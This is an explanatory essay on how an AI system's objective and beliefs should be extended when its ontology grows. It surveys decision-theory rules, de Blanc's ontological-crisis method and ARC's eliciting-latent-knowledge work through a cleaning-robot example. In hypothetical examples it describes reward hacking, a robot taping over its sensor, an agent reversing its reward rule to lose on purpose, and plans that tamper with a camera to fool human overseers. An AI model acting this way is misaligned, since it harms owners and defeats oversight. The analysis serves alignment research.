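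Consistency checks won't find this mistake, because Jeffrey's formula only requires the coarse value to be the weighted average of the fine values. It doesn't determine which fine values are the owner's. Values of 8 and −2 average to 7 when 10 per cent of vases break, but values of 7 and 7 average to 7 whatever the share, so a system that assigns 7 to both kinds of cleaning also satisfies the formula.

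Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward, have studied the same gap. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that is positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. The two rewards may differ by any amount in cases that the base policy rarely or never reaches. The score of 7 for cleaning and 0 for not cleaning meets this definition if the base policy breaks one vase in ten. But optimizing the score can produce a policy worse than the base policy. In the paper's driving example, the optimized policy earns less true reward than typical human drivers do.

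Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how much depends on which policies are available. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one available policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot gets one point for each room it cleans, while the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ignores these differences but never reverses a true preference. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the robot will choose to clean the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5, over the kitchen alone.

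The vase example passes their test at first, when the only choice is between an ordinary cleaning and none. It fails once careless cleaning becomes a separate option, because careless cleaning scores higher than leaving the room alone (7 against 0) but is worse for the owner (−2 against 0). Learning a feature can therefore make an unchanged objective hackable by giving the system more options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including randomized ones, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those in which both rank all policies the same way or one values all policies equally. This standard is demanding, as they acknowledge, because two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders are enough to make the pair hackable, even if no system would ever move from one policy to the other.

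One remedy is to keep the system close to the behaviour for which the average was correct. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that penalizes a policy for departing from a baseline in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. For the cleaning robot, this would keep breakage near 10 per cent, so the value of 7 would stay roughly accurate. But if the robot could protect every vase, staying near the baseline would lose it a point per cleaning. The paper's own method trains the policy against a set of plausible proxies. In principle, this could protect a vase that nobody mentioned, as long as the robot's description of the room distinguishes intact vases from broken ones.

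### Refining before choosing

An agent that can refine its values along with its options is in a better position. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) begins with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and whatever one gains the other loses. After some thought, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" therefore includes giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker, which is better for both than the split they first had in mind.

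London and Mohseni model this in Jeffrey's framework. A *binary refinement* splits an act A into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are two ways of doing A that the agent hadn't considered. Repeated splits can produce any number of ways of doing A, and splitting a catch-all act for "something else" models expansion. Before refining, the agent has only expectations about the values it will assign to the two versions, u₁ and u₂, and about q, the probability of the first version if it does A.

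They constrain these expectations with the *refinement reflection principle*:

U₀(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂].

Here U₀(A) is the agent's present valuation of A, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks it might conclude. Under the principle, an agent shouldn't expect further thought to make A look better or worse on average. If it does expect that, it should revise its valuation now. The principle is looser than reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the old probabilities in the same proportions to one another.

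Their main theorem is that refining the best available act before choosing has a strictly positive expected value, assuming that refining is free and that the agent sees some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as great as any average of them, and strictly greater if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. If the agent refines A, it can pick the better version and get the larger number. Otherwise it gets the average, which by the reflection principle equals the value it already assigned to A.

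In the vase example the average is 7 and the maximum is 8, so an owner who refines "room cleaned" gains 1. An owner who isn't sure what refinement will reveal still expects to gain. If there is an even chance that the new distinction doesn't matter and both versions are worth 7, the expected value after refining is 7.5. The owner gains only if they can choose between the versions. If breakage were pure luck and no other plan were available, learning about it would leave the value at 7.

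Refining usually takes time and effort. London and Mohseni subtract a fixed amount c for each refinement and prove that, if each one brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least c. With gains of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 and c = 0.3, it should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.8. Shrinking gains are plausible for someone who looks into the most promising distinctions first, but less so for a system that comes across features in no particular order. If the first distinction is between two kinds of dust and is worth 0.1, an agent that assumes shrinking gains will stop there, even if the next distinction would have involved the vase.

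### When somebody else does the choosing

The theorem is about an agent whose refined values are its own. London and Mohseni have in mind changes that come from "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". An AI system that refines its objective may satisfy every condition of the theorem and do better by its own standard, but produce worse results by its designers' standard.

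Suppose the system learns to tell careful cleanings from careless ones and refines its score without consulting anyone. Careless cleanings take ten minutes less, and the system counts each minute saved as 0.1 points, so it rates careless cleanings one point higher.

| How the cleaning goes | Share so far | Worth to the owner | Worth by the system's refined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact | 90% | 8 | 6.9 |
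| Vase broken | 10% | −2 | 7.9 |
| Average | | 7 | 7 |

Both columns average to 7, so the system's refinement satisfies the reflection principle just as the owner's does. The system picks the careless version and gains 0.9 by its own score, while the owner's value falls from 7 to −2. The proof no longer applies because its key step compares an average with the largest of the *same* numbers. Here the system picks the row with the largest number in its own column, and the owner gets the value in that row of the other column.

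Let m be the probability that the system picks the version the owner prefers, and let q be the share of cleanings that went that way before the system could choose. The owner's gain from letting it choose is (m − q) · (u₁ − u₂), where u₁ is the owner's value for the better version and u₂ the value for the worse one, so the gain is positive only if m is greater than q. With vases, the system has to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time to do better than a robot that can't tell the difference. If half the vases had been breaking anyway, it would only have to be right more than 50 per cent of the time. Letting the system act on a new concept is therefore riskiest where things were already going well by default.

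Requiring the system's values to stay the same on average as it learns would not be enough either. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Either way, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the expected reward function doesn't change. The agent still has a reason to reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

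Armstrong and colleagues therefore want a stronger property. The learning process should be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control. They compare the agent to a child who asks a parent which career to value. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child can only discover it. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. London and Mohseni's theorem would benefit the owner only if the system's refined values tracked the owner's in this stronger sense and were also accurate.

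London and Mohseni also prove results for two parties with different values. When two people bargain over something and then discover that they care about different parts of it, both can expect to do better. If each wants exactly the part the other doesn't, their payoffs double. Refinement can also turn a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, into one where both can gain. The proof assumes that the new payoffs don't tend to favour one player at the other's expense, and the result doesn't hold for games like chess and poker, where the rules guarantee opposition. But in these models each party can refuse a deal or choose its own moves, whereas an owner who has handed over the cleaning can do neither while the robot is working.

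The economics paper *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal in this position, who can't say how likely different circumstances are and delegates to a better-informed agent. The principal restricts the agent to a set of permitted actions. The best rule sets a threshold for leaving a default action and limits the agent's freedom beyond it. A robot could similarly have a default way of cleaning, with a few permitted exceptions. But the model assumes that the two parties' preferences are partly aligned. Both want a higher action in the same circumstances, and the agent wants it somewhat higher than the principal does. That assumption doesn't hold for the system in the table, which ranks the two kinds of cleaning in the opposite order to the owner.

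A principal also has to know which actions it could permit. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies an agent who is aware of feasible actions that the principal has never considered. It gives conditions under which the agent does best by keeping the principal unaware of relevant actions, because interfering with the agent's choices is then worse for the principal, and the principal lets the agent keep more of the benefit from what it knows.

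## The conservative answer: extend old preferences by rule when awareness grows

Under Jeffrey's formula, a system that has just learned to notice vases may give them almost any value, provided the averages still match the values it assigned before. A conservative rule removes some of this freedom by having the agent keep its old beliefs and preferences except where the new concept affects them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, trace the idea to a maxim of ordinary Bayesian learning, which is to hold fixed "any credences that are not directly affected by the learning experience". (A credence is a degree of belief.) The rule is appealing for AI because designers settled some comparisons when they wrote the objective, and a new concept is not in itself a reason to revise them.

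### Why Bayes' rule is no help

When it occurred to you that Jan might be a leftist, you had no earlier probability to update, and starting the new possibility at zero wouldn't have helped. Suppose the cleaning robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the next patch of floor being dusty and 0.4 to its being clean, and then realizes that a patch could be under water. The two old probabilities already add up to 1, which leaves none for flooding. If the robot gives flooding a probability of zero, no evidence can ever raise it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies that zero by another number.

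Having no concept of flooding also differs from being certain that it won't happen. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and shows how an agent's choices distinguish unawareness from certainty. An agent who is certain that the floor is dry doesn't care what a bet pays if the floor is wet, but does care what it pays if the floor is dry. An agent without the concept doesn't care what the bet pays in either case.

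### Reverse Bayesianism

*Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), sets out the best-known conservative rule. It builds states from acts and consequences, so that each state specifies what every act would lead to. A robot that can sweep or mop, and that knows two possible results, has four states. If it discovers a third result, such as warped floorboards, it has nine states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, it has eight, because each old state splits in two. A new consequence therefore expands the set of states, and a new act refines it. Agents can also discover that an act may have a consequence they had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

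Two axioms connect preferences before and after a discovery. One requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as it did before. The other, which Karni and Vierø call awareness consistency, applies to two acts that have the same result as each other in each new state. The agent must rank them as it did before it knew of those states.

Awareness consistency keeps the odds of "dusty" against "clean" the same. Before the robot knows about floods, a bet that pays 2 if the patch is dusty is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and a bet that pays 3 if the patch is clean is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot is indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything on a flooded patch, so awareness consistency requires the robot to stay indifferent once it knows about floods. Twice the new probability of "dusty" must then equal three times the new probability of "clean", which keeps the ratio of "dusty"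 to "clean" at 1.5. If the robot gives flooding a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because learning that the patch isn't flooded would take the robot back to 0.6 and 0.4 by Bayes' rule.

Karni and Vierø admit that their theory doesn't predict the 0.2, and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't predict an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of a theory of consistency. But to choose, a robot needs both that number and the utility of the new consequence, and the theorem also places no limit on the utility.

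Suppose sweeping is worth 5 on a dusty patch and 0 on a clean one, while polishing is worth 2 on both. If the probability of dust is 0.6, sweeping has an expected value of 3 and polishing has 2. Once flooding has a probability of 0.2, dry patches contribute 2.4 to the expected value of sweeping and 1.6 to that of polishing, so sweeping leads by 0.8 before flooded patches are counted. If sweeping a flooded patch ruins the motor, for a value of −10, and polishing it does no harm, then polishing is better by 1.2 overall. This reversal doesn't violate awareness consistency, because the two plans have different results on a flooded patch. The axiom preserves old preferences only between plans that do equally well in the new states, and real plans often won't.

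### Dietrich's theorem

Karni and Vierø keep the old utilities fixed. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) lets awareness of outcomes and states become finer or broader, and finds that utilities may have to change as well.

In Dietrich's model an agent moves between contexts. In each one it has a list of outcomes and a list of states, and each item on a list covers many possibilities that an all-knowing observer would distinguish. The agent need not think of the items as groups. Someone can value "having close friends" without considering the countless forms this could take. Dietrich adapts Savage's axioms to this setting and proves that an agent satisfies them if and only if it maximizes expected utility in every context and its numbers obey three rules:

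1. The utilities of outcomes that appear in two contexts differ only by an increasing affine transformation, which means multiplying them all by one positive number and adding one constant.
2. The probabilities of events that appear in two contexts are proportional.
3. Enough events have the same probability wherever the agent considers them. Coin tosses and dice rolls are the usual examples.

Under Rule 1, the robot's scores of 0, 7 and 9 could become 1, 15 and 19. The gap between the upper two would still be two sevenths of the gap between the lower two, so no choice among gambles on these outcomes would change. If awareness never varies, the first two rules have no effect and the theorem reduces to Savage's.

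It might seem that the agent could choose one scale and keep it. Dietrich shows that this is not always possible. Suppose an agent has six outcomes, a to f, but never considers more than four at once:

| Context | Gap between a and b | Gap between c and d | Gap between e and f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | not considered | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | not considered |
| Third | not considered | 1 | 2 |

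Any two contexts share only two outcomes, and stretching and shifting can always make two pairs of numbers match, so rule 1 holds throughout. But if we rescale the contexts so that the first matches the second and the second matches the third, the gap between e and f is twice as large in the third as in the first, so no single scale fits all three. A robot that only adds outcomes avoids the problem, because each context contains all the earlier ones and its designers can set the scale at the start. A system that also drops parts of its ontology, as some game-playing coding agents do, could have this problem.

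The rules cover only what is present both before and after awareness grows. When the robot learns to tell whole vases from broken ones, two new outcomes replace "fast clean" in its list. Rule 1 then applies to the slow clean and to leaving the room alone, but it does not constrain the two new outcomes. Dietrich defines a stricter "classical" agent, for whom the utility of a coarse outcome is always a weighted average of the utilities of the finer ones, as in Jeffrey's theory. But the axioms don't require this, and he doubts that it is realistic, since an agent able to weigh the finer possibilities would presumably have been aware of them. Without this requirement, a coarse outcome can have a lower or higher utility than every finer outcome it contains.

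Probabilities have the same gap. In Dietrich's example, an agent finds "war" between two countries likely, then considers separately whether each country would attack the other and finds both attacks unlikely. This breaks none of Dietrich's rules, because "war" as a single item is no longer on the list. So the agent may reverse its choice between the same two real options merely because it now describes them differently. Karni and Vierø's theorem is stricter. It requires that when a newly discovered act splits old states, the probabilities of each state's parts add up to that state's old probability.

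Dietrich compares the observer's states to Savage's grand world and the agent's own states to a small world. Savage took both as fixed, whereas Dietrich lets the small world change. Savage's postulates also require infinitely many states, while Dietrich's require only that the agent could refine its states when necessary, so each small world can be finite. For instance, adding three rolls of a die splits every state into 216. It remains open whether any of these small worlds is a microcosm. Only events like dice rolls are sure to keep the same probabilities from one context to another, and Savage's condition already held for lotteries but failed for events like Jones's vacation.

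### Bradley's rule, and growth that an agent expects

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends conservative change for both kinds of awareness growth in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Mahtani (2020) describes Bradley's weather example in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. Suppose you give "cold and cloudy" a probability of 0.2 and then realize that the day may or may not be humid. You keep the 0.2 and divide it between the humid and dry versions. If you realize instead that the day might be misty, every old probability may fall, but if "cold and rainy" was four times as likely as "cold and snowy", it still is. Bradley extends the rule from beliefs to preferences. He holds that finding your categories too coarse gives you no reason to change your attitude to the coarse prospects themselves.

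This is plausible for a person whose old attitude took some account of how such days usually go, but it works badly for an objective whose designers ignored something. They scored the fast clean at 9, although with a 0.3 chance of a broken vase it is worth only 6 to the owner. A robot that follows Bradley's rule has to keep 9 as the average over the two outcomes. It could give 12 to a clean that leaves the vase whole and 2 to one that breaks it. The difference of 10 matches the owner's own judgment, but because the average is still 9, the robot keeps the designers' mistake and still prefers the fast clean to the slow one at 7.

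An agent may also expect its awareness to grow without knowing how. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* applies *reflection principles* to this case, which connect the agent's present attitudes to the ones it expects to have later. Roughly, the agent's present probability for a proposition should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after the discovery. (London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle does the same for the value of an act.) If the robot is sure that it will soon discover some third condition of the floor, and that it will give this condition a probability of 0.2, it expects to give "dusty" 0.48. It should therefore give "dusty" 0.48 now and reserve 0.2 for a catch-all that covers conditions it can't yet describe.

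### The other tenant and the other tails

In Mahtani's main counterexample, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 each to its being the landlord and its being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If every ratio between old propositions has to stay the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must remain equally likely, so you have to give zero probability to the possibility you just thought of, that the other tenant is singing.

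Steele and Stefánsson had already argued that reverse Bayesianism doesn't hold in general, and proposed a restricted version. The ratio between two propositions' probabilities has to stay the same only if the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison, meaning that it either excludes both propositions or, if true, would leave their ratio unchanged. Another tenant's singing excludes both the landlord and Bob, so those two stay equally likely. It doesn't exclude "a tenant", so the probability of that can rise. If the other tenant gets 0.2, the landlord and Bob get 0.4 each and "a tenant" gets 0.6, which seems right.

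Mahtani then changes the example to a coin toss. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. You then realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. "Heads" now corresponds to the landlord, "lion" to Bob, and "tails" to "a tenant". The restricted rule therefore keeps heads and "lion" equal, and if Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads falls to 0.4. But a new engraving is no reason to think that a fair coin favours tails, so heads should stay at 0.5 and "lion" should fall to 0.3.

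Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will work, because the two cases have the same form but different right answers. She attributes the difference to attitudes you had without being conscious of them. A first-time guest in what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but an old friend who had often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished, even if neither guest had ever considered whether there was another tenant.

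The cleaning robot could easily meet such a case if it treats "grey on camera" and "dusty" as the same thing and gives both a probability of 0.6. Suppose it then learns that shadows can make clean patches look grey. If the 0.6 came from counting grey patches, the probability of "grey" should stay at 0.6. But if a third of those patches are clean and in shadow, "dusty" falls to 0.4 and "clean" rises to 0.6, so clean is now more likely than dusty, where before it was less likely. The robot can't work out this change from its old probabilities alone, because the change depends on which of them it had measured.

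*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) replies by separating a change in the set of possibilities from the extension of beliefs to the new set. It argues that Mahtani's cases require a theory of the first step before anyone can state a rule for the second. This seems to locate the difficulty correctly, but a designer would still have to get the first step right, which for the robot includes deciding whether the old "dusty" meant dust or greyness.

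Others have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, considers a patient who gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants and that he doesn't have the second. Under Piermont's *extended Bayesianism*, the patient first divides the old 1/4 between the variants, say equally, and then updates as usual. The new probabilities of A, B and C are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but it is now four times as likely as C instead of twice. The ratio between two probabilities may change only when the evidence rules out part of one of the two possibilities.

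Piermont also notes that this stops being useful when the evidence rules out part of every old possibility. The only remaining requirement is then that anything with zero probability stays at zero. He calls learning such evidence a paradigm shift, though it may be ordinary for a robot. A vase can stand on a dusty patch or a clean one, so "there is a vase here" rules out part of each possibility, and a robot that learns it may revise the probability of dust up or down. Many learned features probably apply across old categories in this way, since a distinction within only one category would often be less useful.

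### Making room for what nobody has thought of

An agent can reasonably estimate how often new things turn up without knowing what they will be. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) describes an urn in which coloured balls stand for known kinds of thing and a black ball stands for novelty. Under a rule that De Morgan published in 1838, the black ball has a weight of 1, and each known kind has a weight equal to the number of times it has come up. After six dusty patches and four clean ones, the next patch is dusty with probability 6/11, clean with probability 4/11 and something new with probability 1/11. If that patch is flooded, the probabilities for the one after it become 6/12 for dusty, 4/12 for clean, 1/12 for flooded and 1/12 for something new. The ratio of dusty to clean stays at 1.5, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

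Rules of this family assume that every draw works in much the same way. That is reasonable for patches of one office floor, but less so for a robot just moved to a factory. The rules also predict only that something new will happen, not what it will be. The economist Mark Machina wrote that a catch-all state has "a very ill-defined consequence", but calculating expected utility requires a number for that consequence.

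In November 2026, Dominitz and Manski proposed a way to manage without an exact number in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. Classical theory treats a state as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, including a residual state for everything nobody has described. The degree measures how firmly a state belongs on the list of possible states, whereas a probability measures how likely the state is, assuming the list is complete. The degrees needn't add up to 1, so a planner can raise one without lowering the others. For example, a climate planner could give each existing climate model its own degree and use the residual state to allow for the possibility that none of them is right.

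One of their decision rules multiplies the value of an act in each state by the state's degree and adds up the results. If the degrees have a finite total and there is no residual state, this ranks acts exactly as expected utility would with the degrees rescaled to add up to 1. When there is a residual state, however, they ask only for limits on how much better one act could be than another.

Suppose the robot has one listed state, with a degree of 1, in which the fast clean beats the slow one by 2 points. The residual state has a degree of 0.2. If the designers think the slow clean could be better by at most 8 points in unforeseen circumstances, its weighted advantage there is at most 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the fast clean still ranks higher. If they think the slow clean could be anywhere from 5 points worse to 15 points better, the fast clean's weighted lead runs from −1 to 3, and the rule gives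 no ranking. The designers could then use minimax regret, which picks the act with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Weighted by degree, the fast clean could fall short by 0.2 × 15 = 3 and the slow one by at most 2, so the robot should clean slowly. This makes precise the intuition that a robot should take more care when it may be missing something. But the result depends on the figure of 15, which is someone's judgement about how bad an unimagined outcome could be.

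### What a robot would do with its old score

Each rule would have the robot keep something different from the objective and beliefs it started with, and each needs something from outside.

| Rule | What the robot keeps | What somebody still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Bayesianism (Karni and Vierø) | Its old scores, and the odds between dusty and clean | The probability and score of a flooded patch |
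| Dietrich's rules | The relative gaps between scores of surviving outcomes, and the odds between surviving events | Scores for the two kinds of fast clean |
| Bradley's rule | The score of 9 for a fast clean as a whole | How to divide the 9 between whole and broken vases |
| The restricted rule (Steele and Stefánsson) | The odds between possibilities to which the new concept is irrelevant | A judgement of what is irrelevant |
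| Extended Bayesianism (Piermont) | The odds between possibilities that the evidence leaves whole | How the old probabilities divide between finer cases |
| Degrees of membership (Dominitz and Manski) | Its comparison of plans in the listed states | The degree of the residual state, and limits on what could happen there |

None of these rules determines the value of the new possibility, and software may assign one by accident. Suppose the designers score leaving the room alone at 0, a slow clean at 7 and a fast clean at 9. They could equally have written −10, −3 and −1, since subtracting 10 from every score changes no choice among these outcomes. Now the robot learns that it could flood the room, and the program gives any outcome missing from its list a score of 0. Flooding the room is then as good as leaving it alone on the first scale, and the best thing the robot can do on the second.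 Reverse Bayesianism and Dietrich's rules treat the two scales as the same objective, so designers could not learn from either that the choice of scale now matters.

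## The translation answer: the objective must be mapped into the new ontology

The conservative rules extend old scores to new possibilities, but they only work if the new model still contains the old outcomes. If the cleaning robot's new model has no entry for "dust", a rule that preserves the dust score has nothing to apply to. The translation answer is to work out which old state each new state corresponds to and give the new state the old one's score. In his 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc proposed a way to do this automatically.

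Designers could try to avoid the problem by defining the objective on sensor readings alone, since a system's sensors stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the values that arrive on a reward channel, whatever it comes to believe about the world. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about what the agent does to its surroundings, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. The agent may also manipulate the signal. For example, a robot scored on its dust sensor could get a perfect score by taping over the sensor.

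### Matching two models

De Blanc's method applies to *finite state models*. Such a model has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. A table T for each action gives these probabilities. The next state determines how likely each sensor reading is, and a table A gives those probabilities. The old model's tables are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁.

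The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. Which old state a new state corresponds to can be uncertain, so φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc reasons that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, and to match the states exactly if the models differ only in those names. He therefore looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse. The two maps are good if translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back gives what the new model predicts. The same should work in the other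 direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

De Blanc measures how far a prediction is off with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are p and the approximate ones are q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)), summed over the possible results i.

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that really happen. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if the true result is certain and q gave it a probability of 1/2, and 2 if q gave it 1/4. If q ruled out something that can happen, the divergence is infinite. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize the total

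Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where the sums run over the actions, and each D adds up the divergences for all the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, but the tables then have the wrong sizes to multiply, and de Blanc's text describes the version above.)

### A corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

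His program used hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and makes small changes as long as they lower the total. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and the program found several of those. The best map from ten runs was this:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
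| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which agrees with what most people would expect the agent to do.

The new middle place fits less well because the old model has nothing like it, so φ splits it about evenly between old places 2 and 3. The new model predicts with certainty that moving left from the new middle place leads to new place 2. The prediction that goes through the old model and back gives this outcome a probability of only about 0.355, for a divergence of about 1.5. When the new middle place is translated to the old model and back, it comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time, so de Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state is true only of the ends.

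This did no harm because nobody had assigned any value to the middle of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand at old place 2, where there is a charging point, the translated goal would have given new place 2 a utility of 1 and the new middle place 0.503, as if the middle place had half a charging point.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with time steps of different lengths. He also wants designers to be able to score only some of a model's states and have the agent generalize to the rest, which his method doesn't allow.

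### Good predictions, wrong values

A larger difficulty is that the method measures only predictions. Suppose a robot can be in one of two rooms, a nursery or a storeroom. Its only action takes it to the other room, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. The designers want it in the nursery. If the new model also has two rooms, matching each room to itself gives a total divergence of zero, but so does swapping them, which would send the robot to the storeroom. The search is equally likely to find either map, because the two states differ only in their names, which the method ignores.

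Real rooms usually differ in some way that a sensor can detect, so exact ties like this should be rare. Refinement causes trouble much more often. When the robot learns to tell whole vases from broken ones, the old state "room clean" splits in two. The natural map sends both new states back to "room clean", so they get the same score. The translation is accurate, but it preserves the designers' failure to account for broken vases.

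Expansion is worse, because φ has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones, so a translated utility must fall within the range of the old utilities. If the designers scored a dusty floor at 0 and a clean one at 7, a flooded floor must get a score from 0 to 7. If water looks dust-free to the sensor, the score may well be close to 7. The conservative rules left the value of flooding open, but de Blanc's method assigns one based on how closely flooding resembles the old states in what the robot can see and do.

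### Diamonds after a change of physics

In a standard thought experiment in AI alignment, an agent's only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since diamond consists of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent's model treats carbon atoms as a basic kind of object, and its objective counts the ones bonded to four others. The agent then does experiments that only nuclear and quantum physics can explain.

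If the programmers built the agent to consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, its best explanation for what it observes may be that a gigantic computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and nobody can predict what it would do.

If the agent can adopt the new physics but still counts only the old kind of carbon, it gives every quantum world a score of zero. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure that it lives in a quantum world. One plan would turn a mountain into diamond in that world. Another would achieve nothing there but would make a single diamond if the old physics is right. The agent prefers the second plan, because its expected score is 0.000001 and the first plan's is zero.

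A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and would keep making diamonds. There is no general formula for getting an agent to do this, and even the sensible translation leaves some cases open. Ordinary carbon has six neutrons, while carbon-14 has eight and forms the same chemical bonds. A map that aims to preserve the old model's predictions would treat the two alike, since the old model made predictions about bonds and not about nuclei. But diamond made of carbon-14 would be radioactive and would slowly turn into nitrogen. Someone who wanted diamonds for rings would probably not count it, and someone who wanted them for drill bits might. The programmers' definition doesn't settle the matter, because they had never heard of neutrons. (Research on concept extrapolation deals with extending a concept to cases like this.)

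People seem to cope with such changes fairly well. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that this is because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which involve things like tables and chairs. The discovery of quarks didn't change how people felt about chairs, because those feelings didn't depend on what atoms were made of. This suggests that designers should define objectives in terms of high-level things and let the system's model of the underlying physics change freely. But the system's model must then still contain those things, which research on "natural latents" gives some reason to expect. Demski and Garrabrant also note that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict each other, and they would like to know what happens to values when the high-level model changes. A cleaning robot is more likely to face a change of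 that kind, because it will probably find a more efficient way to represent floors long before it discovers new physics.

### The translator and the human simulator

De Blanc wrote out both of his models by hand, so he could see which state was the right end of the corridor. In a neural network, *gradient descent*, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors, produces the model, and people can read only parts of it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) therefore ask whether training could produce the translation as well. *ARC's first technical report*, the Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

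Christiano and colleagues use the example of the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecasts look best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The forecast would still look fine, but to produce it correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If its answers were reliable, people could reject plans that only look good. They argue that honest answers to such simple questions may be enough to define an acceptable objective, even for a very powerful system.

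The desired reporter is the *direct translator*. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these descriptions applies. This maps a single concept between ontologies, as de Blanc's φ does for a whole model.

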